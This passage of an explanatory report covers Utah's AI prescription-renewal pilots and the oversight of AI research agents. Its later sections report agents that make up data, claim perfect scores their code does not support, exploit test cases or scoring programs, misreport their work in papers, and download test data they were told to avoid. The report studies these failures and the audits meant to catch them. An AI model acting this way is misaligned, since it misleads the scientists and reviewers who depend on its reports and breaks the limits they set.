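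Developers can correct a confidence score that is consistently too high. If an agent's answers are right only 90% of the time when it gives a score of 99%, developers can treat that score as 90%. But this kind of correction doesn't help if the agent gives the same score to safe and dangerous cases. Many developers therefore add fixed rules, such as sending every pregnant patient to a clinician. These rules don't need an estimate of *p*, but they catch only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance.

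### Learning when to defer

In "learning to defer", researchers try to train a system to decide directly which cases to hand over to a clinician. They use past cases for which they know both the correct answer and what a clinician decided. Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps, and for the clinician's errors and time on the cases it hands over. The system gradually learns to hand over cases where the clinician's advantage is large enough to justify her time.

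This differs from handing over whatever the system is unsure about. If an X-ray is too blurred for anyone to read, *p* is high, but so is *q*, so sending the image to a radiologist achieves little and the patient needs another X-ray. Handing over a case can also help when the system is fairly confident, if a clinician would almost certainly get it right. The model in the 2020 study of breast cancer in lymph nodes learned to defer in a similar way.

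The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent because a treatment plan can be wrong in dozens of ways, whereas a slide either contains cancer or doesn't, and hospitals rarely have a clinician's independent decision for each of them. The training also assumes that *q* stays the same, but a doctor who receives only difficult cases, late in a long shift, may make more errors than she did in the training data. A clinic with too few doctors would also have to rank cases by how much each would benefit from a handover and send only as many as its doctors could handle.

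### How a renewal works in Utah

Doctronic's pilot opened to patients in January 2026. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms. Despite its title, this is the final text, signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company while it tests the agent, but injured patients keep their legal remedies.

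Suppose a woman in rural Utah is about to run out of metformin, a diabetes drug. She would go through these steps:

1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a doctor.
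4. The agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about her other medicines and whether she has had the right monitoring tests.
5. The agent compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

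The woman can ask for a human at any point. According to Medical Economics (2026), a renewal costs $4, and patients whose requests the agent does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician. But if the software cannot read the photograph or match the name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants, inhalers and blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

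In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says that most of the drugs are low risk, which seems right for much of the list. But the agreement applies the same phases of review to a patient who takes melatonin and one who takes apixaban to prevent a stroke, even though *L* in the escalation rule is vastly different for the two.

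### What doctors review in each phase

The agreement withdraws human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which this report calls asynchronous oversight. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision retrospectively. In the third phase, they review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the medical licensing board, also describes a required review soon after the prescription goes out, and places random sampling in phase three. The head of the state's AI office can still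 amend the plan in writing.

Sources differ on the size of the first phase. The agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, while Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review 250 decisions in each class of drug. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the agent had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in all nine classes before moving to the next phase, and had not yet done so. The drug list has nine classes, so a requirement of 250 per class would mean at least 2,250 reviewed renewals.

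Another Utah pilot has clearer requirements. Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric drugs, and Utah Department of Commerce gives the level of agreement with doctors that it must reach before each reduction in review:

| Stage | Doctronic's agreement | Legion's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
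| Doctors review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no passing score. The state can therefore decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results. A passing score set in advance would be harder to lower under pressure from a company that wants to expand.

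### The results so far

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

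For every 100 cases, these percentages work out as follows:

| | First reviewer agreed | First reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
| Agent escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 (thought it overly cautious) |

Doctors therefore thought that about 26 of the 100 cases needed more attention, and the agent escalated 19 of them, or about three-quarters. That share is much lower than 91%, and it is more relevant once doctors no longer see the renewals that the agent approves.

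A second doctor reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with the agent. Doctronic reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. If only the cases that both doctors questioned count as missed, the agent escalated about 90% of the cases that needed attention. But reviewing only the questioned renewals can only raise the agent's score. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved, and the published figures do not include a second review of those. The 91% is probably the fairer measure of agreement with a single doctor, and the 97% is a favorable estimate of how many renewals were appropriate.

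Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% requirement, although the two companies may calculate agreement differently. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, claims more modestly that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. That standard is reasonable for judgments on which good doctors differ, but it is less reassuring if all the reviewers are missing the same blood test result, because they would then agree with one another and with the agent for the wrong reason.

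The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. They also knew the agent's decision, so some of the agreement may reflect automation bias. An early commentary by Mello, summarized in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, criticized the state for not planning an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing the reviews.

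In October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most about a quarter. This is far below the 72% in the earlier results, so the two figures probably count different things. For example, the 72% may leave out people who asked for a drug not on the list or quit before the interview ended. Whatever the reason, the pilot has helped fewer of the people who tried it than the 72% suggests.

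The October data also include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the agent. If doctors had reviewed 600 renewals, these would make up 2.2%. The company has reported no adverse events, but doctors were still checking renewals before they went out. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the company's own analyses rated the risk in the disagreements up to then as minor to moderate at most. But if the agent kept making such recommendations at a rate of 2.2%, 10,000 renewals without prior review would include more than 200 of them.

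### What the reviewed cases can prove

Even a perfect record would leave some doubt, just as the absence of safety stops in AMIE's Boston trial did. By the same calculation, if doctors review *n* cases and find no failure, the highest failure rate *f* that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
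|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The disagreements over the phases greatly affect which failure rates a perfect record can rule out. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes of drug, each class would have only about 28, and a perfect record would not rule out a 10% failure rate for blood thinners. With 250 cases in each class, it would rule out rates above 1.2%. If doctors reviewed only a tenth of the 1,000 cases in phase two, a perfect record in those reviews would rule out rates above 3%, instead of 0.3%.

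Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how much harm the failures could cause. If the agent renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 300 unsafe renewals. That might be acceptable if most involved an antihistamine that the patient no longer needed, but not if they involved a drug that could stop the heart.

A passing score below 100% leaves more doubt. Legion can have up to four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still exceed 98% agreement. With four, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass this test by luck about one time in eight. The next 1,000 cases provide a much better test, but those patients receive their drugs before anyone checks.

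These calculations also assume that every reviewed case is an independent test of the same system. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient with failing kidneys provide less information than renewals for three different patients. The company may also change the agent. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the results showed that the agent was too cautious. That might spare doctors some of the 8.7 unnecessary escalations in every 100 cases, but the agent might also approve some of the 19.3 renewals that doctors thought it was right to escalate. If the company loosens the threshold, the cases that doctors reviewed under the old one no longer show how safe the agent is.

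ACDIS quotes the state as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it is in no hurry to reduce that caution. The costs in the escalation rule support this view. Returning to full review would be sensible whenever the company loosens the escalation threshold, adds a class of drugs or replaces the underlying model.

Some harm also appears only after the review is over. A doctor reviewing a case can notice that the agent failed to ask about bleeding, but she cannot tell that the patient's kidney function will decline over the next year because nobody ordered a test. Detecting such harm would require following patients for months and comparing them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

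Sampling in phase three is meant to show whether the agent is getting worse. It does little to protect an individual patient, because a 5–10% sample will miss any particular unsafe renewal at least nine times out of ten. It is also slow to reveal a decline. If the agent handled 1,000 renewals a month and three were unsafe, a 10% sample would find one about every three months on average. Doctors would find problems sooner if they sampled more of the renewals for blood thinners and heart drugs and fewer of those for vitamins.

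### Data the agent does not see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter calling for an immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, has said that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

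Jaiswal and colleagues raise the strongest technical objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to Nonalgorithmic, they observe that public materials do not show that the agent can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Suppose that the 100 complicated cases among the 1,000 imaginary patients are people whose kidneys have begun to fail, which only a blood test would reveal. Without the test, the agent can only estimate a 3% risk for everyone, and the benefit of escalation disappears. A doctor who reviews the same file may do no better, because *q* is then almost as high as *p*. More cautious wording in the agent's instructions would not help her find the 100 patients either.

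An agent can, however, treat a missing result as a reason to escalate. Doctronic's agent asks patients whether they have had the right tests, and it escalated some cases because the patient needed new laboratory work. This gives patients some protection, but they may not remember when they were last tested or what the result was. It would be safer to require a recent result on file before the agent could renew the drug.

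The state refused to suspend the pilot. It replied to the board that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic did not meet safety benchmarks. The doctor's review is a good defense of phase one, but it does not apply to the later phases. The board also has no veto. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates an industry must sign each agreement, and for Doctronic that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which the board only advises. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor.

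A critic interviewed in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) thought the state should suspend the pilot and redesign it to address these concerns. He also worried that a hasty introduction could damage public trust in AI. Suspension would have protected few patients at the time, since doctors were already reviewing every renewal. But it would have given the state a chance to set passing scores and decide which records the agent needed before that review ended.

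### How ordinary renewals compare

The state made its fullest case in May, in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It argues that the fair comparison is with actual practice, in which prescriptions are often renewed without a careful reassessment. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they usually cannot see. In Utah, a pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

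This comparison is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a doctor studies the chart before every renewal, but the memorandum acknowledges that it is not a complete defense. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine him, but the agent has neither advantage. The memorandum also acknowledges that long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

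The state also estimates that missed medicines cause about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That number covers all reasons for not taking a drug, including cost, side effects and forgetting, and faster renewals can address only some of them. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. The possible benefit is still large enough to justify a careful trial. The state acknowledged in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

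The memorandum describes three ways to deal with the missing records. The strictest would let the agent renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's EHR or the patient agreed to a free video visit with a clinician. The least strict would leave the pilot unchanged. The memorandum recommends a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to allow EHR retrieval or accept the video visit, but could still serve those who declined both once it had recorded their reasons.

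The argument for the compromise is that a strict requirement would exclude some of the people who most need easier renewals. According to one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But these patients may also be the ones whose health has changed without anyone noticing. A better compromise might vary the requirement by drug, with no record needed for an allergy tablet but a recent kidney test required for metformin.

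### Changes to the drug list

The memorandum defends the lack of records partly by claiming that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone), and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that doctors need blood tests to use the last two safely. The memorandum also mentions kidney tests for patients on metformin as an advantage of having an EHR.

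It goes on to propose tighter rules for several drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it, along with other drugs of this type |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate after any "yes". Require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
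| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

These changes address much of the objection from Jaiswal and colleagues, because a missing test would prevent renewal of some of the drugs. They also raise the cost of the service, since patients will need more visits and tests. Flecainide is a clear candidate for removal because it can cause a fatal heart rhythm in someone who has had a heart attack, and a patient might have had one since the last prescription.

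According to its slides, the state has removed one drug and clarified the process for others. The removed drug is probably flecainide, and its removal would explain why Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs instead of 192. The slides also list better health record requirements and changes to Doctronic's terms of service to clarify liability. The objections have therefore made the pilot safer, even though the state refused to stop it. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The board might have caught the problem with flecainide before launch if the state had consulted it earlier.

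### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah began adding pilots before it had finished testing the first one. It signed the agreement with Legion in mid-March, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion's AI may renew drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must immediately hand over to a human any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the AI recognizing the signs. A patient in the early stages of mania may feel unusually well and report no problem, and a prescription record would not show a bipolar diagnosis that another doctor made last month.

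In October, the state went further and approved an AI system that can start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices starting from $4.99 a month. In a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug that the patient has tolerated. With a first prescription, the agent has to make those judgments, so Doctronic's results are little evidence of how safe Nolla's system will be, although an error in treating acne will usually do less harm than an error with a blood thinner.

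According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), a fourth company, August AI, has a pilot, and two of the state's major health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider experiment. The state has asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Mello had warned that approving one limited use of AI can soon lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Doctronic wants to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, and has held talks about expanding into Arizona and Wyoming.

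The original pilot has moved more slowly. In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after launch. If the agent must complete 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, it had completed fewer than 600 of the required 2,250 by the end of September. At that pace, phase one would take almost three years, even if patients were spread evenly across the classes. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows only one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating in mid-November, so the state has presumably granted the extension. Unless many more patients use the service or the state relaxes the requirement, the agreement will expire before the agent qualifies to renew prescriptions in every class without a doctor's approval.

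## Checking research agents' work and answering for it

A doctor who reviews one of Doctronic's renewals can read the interview that led to it, but a scientist who receives a paper from a research agent often sees only the finished paper. Before writing it, the agent chose data, wrote code, ran experiments and decided which results to report. It may have gone wrong at any of these steps in a way that no reader could detect.

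### Errors that do not show in the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such errors in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. They invented a task that the underlying LLMs could not have seen in training: finding the hidden rule that divides sequences of colored shapes into two groups.

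In one experiment, researchers secretly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels to the wrong answer, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly could match only about 80% or 70% of them. Yet in 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported a perfect score three times and 97% once. Its code showed that it had often made up its own data or used only part of the data it was given, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. It had not looked at the test labels. Anyone who did not know the labels had been changed could have taken the perfect scores for a success.

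Another experiment examined how the agents choose which results to report. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using one set of data and keep a separate test set for a single final measurement, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. For example, suppose an agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best score will average almost 73%, and a paper that reports only that score will overstate the method's accuracy.

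Luo and colleagues gave each agent five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best score. The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Some of the agents' other choices were merely arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory picked datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four about 80% of the time.

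In an earlier study, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one project, the agent was supposed to try a way of testing a model that needed less computation, using two, three, four or five splits of the data. Its code used two splits every time, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to give better results than the standard one, which is impossible given how the new method is designed. The AI Scientist's own reviewing agent recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious faults.

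That version ran on GPT-4o, and the trial by Kirgis and colleagues showed that newer agents are much better at engineering. The failure rate is therefore out of date, but a newer agent can still write a paper that does not match its code.

### What auditors find in the records

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the records help. They asked an LLM to look for four faults in the agents' projects, first from the paper alone and then with the code and the logs of each step. Half of the projects had the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The LLM was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the records.

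With the records, the auditor detected 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only ten of 100 projects had a fault, it would catch about eight of them and raise 27 false alarms, and someone would have to examine each flagged project. The auditor was a small model from 2025, so a current one would probably do better, but no model can detect a discarded experiment from a paper that does not mention it.

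A larger audit suggests that such problems are still widespread. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 records from agents working on 50 research tasks, with six combinations of LLM and agent software. Their AI tool searched the records for 14 types of research integrity violation and found at least one in 299 of them, with an average of 13 per record. Misreported work and exaggerated contributions made up 58% of the violations. On tasks with an automatic score, agents exploited the test cases or the scoring program in 48% of runs. In open-ended projects, 76% of runs had at least one citation problem.

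In a separate test, about 13% of the tool's findings did not match those of human experts, though it also missed some that the experts had found. Because the average record has 13 findings, these errors hardly change how common the problem looks. The setting matters more, because Siow and colleagues deliberately left private test files within the agents' reach and did not enforce the time limits, so that they could observe violations. Agents in a locked environment would have fewer opportunities to break the rules.

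They also tried correcting the agents during the work. In 60 runs, the tool checked the record as it grew and alerted the agent to each violation. When the agent tried to finish, the software kept the session open until the tool had reviewed the last steps. Violations left at the end fell by 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4 per run. The same LLM monitored the agents and did much of the counting afterwards, so the real reduction could be smaller if the agents mainly fixed what that LLM tends to detect.

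Developers can also build an agent so that its claims are easier to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, an agent that links its conclusions to source passages, code and experiments. In an audit of three research areas, between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims still did not match the evidence linked to them. Three other systems did worse on every comparison.

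Outsiders often cannot carry out such an audit. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the logs or the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The rule is sensible, but few reviewers will read hundreds of pages of logs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that such records are useful only if they reduce the work of reviewing, and proposes testing this by having people review papers with and without them.

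### How DiscoveryAgent keeps a scientist involved

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a system designed around this problem. It works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis:

1. A scientist chooses the hypothesis, usually by editing one that the system has proposed.
2. A director agent breaks the hypothesis into smaller tasks and gives them to other agents, which write code, analyze data or search the literature.
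3. After each task, the software saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the current report. It also keeps earlier versions of the code.
4. At the end of the round, other agents add the findings to a running summary, including hypotheses that failed.
5. The scientist questions an audit agent about the work, then accepts, rewrites or replaces the next hypothesis.

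An audit agent is an LLM with access to all the checkpoints and code. In read-only mode, it can find the evidence behind a claim but cannot change anything. In its other mode, it can also rerun an analysis or try a new one, and it saves the results in a separate folder so nobody confuses them with the original work.

One audit caught the kind of violation that Siow and colleagues describe. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins, with instructions to avoid the test data. An audit agent found that it had downloaded some anyway, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint at the end of round five, blocked the relevant websites and continued from there, losing only the later work.

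Another mistake took knowledge of biology to recognize. During a study of genes and autoimmune disease, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. It therefore treated all genes starting with "CD" as related, although that label covers many unrelated cell-surface molecules. The error undermined that round's conclusion, and the researchers found it only in a later audit.

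The scientists who used the system also had to correct its judgment. An economist studying home insurance in Florida repeatedly had to stop it from drawing causal conclusions from data that supported only a description. The biologist found that it ran many statistical tests and emphasized the results that passed. Steering between rounds lets a scientist correct such problems before more work depends on them. On the protein task, the version that a scientist steered made slightly better predictions than the one that worked alone, but the two used different models for some of the work, so steering may not explain the whole difference.

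### Where "14 times more errors" comes from

Queen and colleagues report that scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. To measure this, they took a paper about an earlier stage of the protein project and inserted 36 errors that contradicted the code or the logs. They had already excluded the easiest errors and some that would have been nearly impossible to find in the time available. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

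| | Paper and code | With an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The ratio of 14 comes from dividing 3.50 by 0.25. The four people without the audit agent found one inserted error among them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7. A report also counted as "valid" only if it matched an inserted error, so some of the other reports may have described real faults that were already in the paper.

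The comparison also does not separate the benefit of DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints from the benefit of having any AI help. The group without an audit agent could not use any AI tools, although many researchers would now ask an LLM to help them search unfamiliar code. A third group with an ordinary coding agent would have separated the two. The large gap between the groups still makes it likely that the audit agent helped, but even with it, the average reviewer found less than 10% of the inserted errors in an hour.

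Queen and colleagues also tested how well an audit agent works without a person. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall *R* (the share of false claims that it flagged):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

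The best auditor scored 0.965 with the checkpoints but 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was almost no help.

Auditors did worse with records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, partly because the evidence was harder to find. One falsified claim in a Kosmos report gave a figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed it because the summary they consulted only pointed to the file with the true number.

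These tests measure whether a claim agrees with the record, which Queen and colleagues acknowledge is different from whether it is scientifically correct. A report that repeated the conclusion about the "CD" genes would have fully agreed with the record. To find that error, a person or model had to question the analysis itself.

### More papers than people can read

An audit agent helps a scientist examine one project closely. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool for surveying many projects at once, tested on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system that started work in February 2026. AIMC places papers on similar subjects close together on a map, colors them by review score and shows which criticisms recur. Papers with low scores more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work or included too little statistical testing.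 A developer who sees the same weakness in dozens of papers can try to fix its cause in the system, which is more efficient than correcting each paper.

AIMC does not check whether any claim is true. An automated reviewer scores the papers, and it gave about three-quarters of them between 5 and 6, so the scores give a reader little basis for choosing among them. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, an LLM that saw only the finished paper was hardly better than chance at finding faults in the method. A paper based on made-up data could therefore look promising. Anyone using such a map to choose papers for a closer audit should also pick some at random.

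Research agents can write papers faster than experts can review them, so someone has to choose which ones to check. FARS wrote at least 166 papers in a little over 417 hours. An expert who spent one working day on each would need about eight months to review what the system produced in 17 days. Adding more AI reviewers would speed up the checking, but someone would then have to decide which of their objections to believe.

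AI companies face the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. One of its employees described realizing, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

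### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests how well people understand their research instead of testing the research itself. An independent auditor chooses an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible for it then explain it in a meeting, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They may not use AI during the meeting.

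The team must understand some parts of the work more deeply than others. It must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced the code. It must be familiar with the key findings and how the results were analyzed. It does not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does when nobody in the field can. No single person needs to know everything, but each key aspect must be understood by at least one team member.

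If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work and delay any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. If the team failed repeatedly, it would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a team fails to understand a fraction *d* of its work, the chance that *k* random audits will reveal at least one failure is

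1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

Ten audits have an 89% chance of revealing that a team does not understand some of its work if the share is 20%, but only an 18% chance if it is 2%. Comprehension audits are therefore much better suited to finding teams that have stopped paying attention than to finding the one experiment that nobody checked. The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

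Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI companies that makes such understanding a condition for continuing the work, and there is no direct evidence yet that the audits would reduce errors. People can also understand an experiment and still be wrong about it, and a researcher could study an AI-written summary the night before an audit. An auditor should be able to tell memorized answers from real understanding by asking what would have happened if one step had been different, but this requires auditors who know the field well, and those people have the least time.

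The proposal is for AI companies, but it would suit university research too. A laboratory head could ask a student to explain an agent's analysis at the whiteboard before they submit the paper. That would take an hour and would probably catch different errors than an audit agent would.

### Limits on what people can submit

Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, have mostly responded by limiting submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, one of the largest, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. The cap can stop one person from posting a hundred papers, but it has much less effect when thousands of people each post one extra.

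SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI topics for a time. According to its director, Cohen (2026), the pause began in November 2025 and lasted about three months, to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. The *AI policy* is meant to make fraudulent research harder to circulate and reduce the moderators' workload. It also notes a problem with any written rule, since LLMs will probably train on the policy's text and may then help people write submissions that satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

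The theoretical computer science conference STOC has gone further in testing whether authors understand their papers. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may submit at most five. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

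The video is a comprehension audit that takes little effort, but it is weaker than live questioning because an author can read out a script that an LLM wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. The committee could strengthen it by picking papers at random and questioning their authors live. Publishing the submissions may do more than the video, because if an author sends in five careless papers, colleagues will see them even if the conference rejects them.

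### Who answers for an AI-assisted paper

Most major journals do not allow an AI to be listed as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explains that an AI tool cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Each human author must approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it, and authors must disclose how they used AI. An author who delegates an analysis to an agent is therefore accountable for it, just as they would be for a student's analysis.

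These duties are easiest to enforce when an error is obvious. Anyone can discover that a cited paper does not exist without seeing the agent's records, and a journal can then reject, correct or retract the paper that cites it. Emami and colleagues report that the ACL 2026 conference on language processing identified over 100 accepted papers with references to nonexistent papers, in addition to the cases from NeurIPS 2025. In May 2026, arXiv also moved to ban researchers for a year if they submit "AI slop", as Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media. A commentator in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) would like less nonsense on the server but doubts that its staff can police so many submissions.

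Invented data are more serious and harder to judge. US rules for federally funded research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. A scientist who publishes an agent's made-up measurements may not have known they were false, so investigators would probably have to decide whether failing to check them was reckless. Plagiarism raises the same question, because the person who submits an AI-written paper may never have seen the work it copies. Emami and colleagues cite an expert review that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers by LLMs and research agents.

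Good records would make these cases easier to decide. If the log shows that the agent replaced missing data with invented numbers and that the author opened and approved the file, a claim of honest error is hard to believe. If the agent left the substitution out of its report, the author has a better defense, though a university might still ask why nobody read the log.

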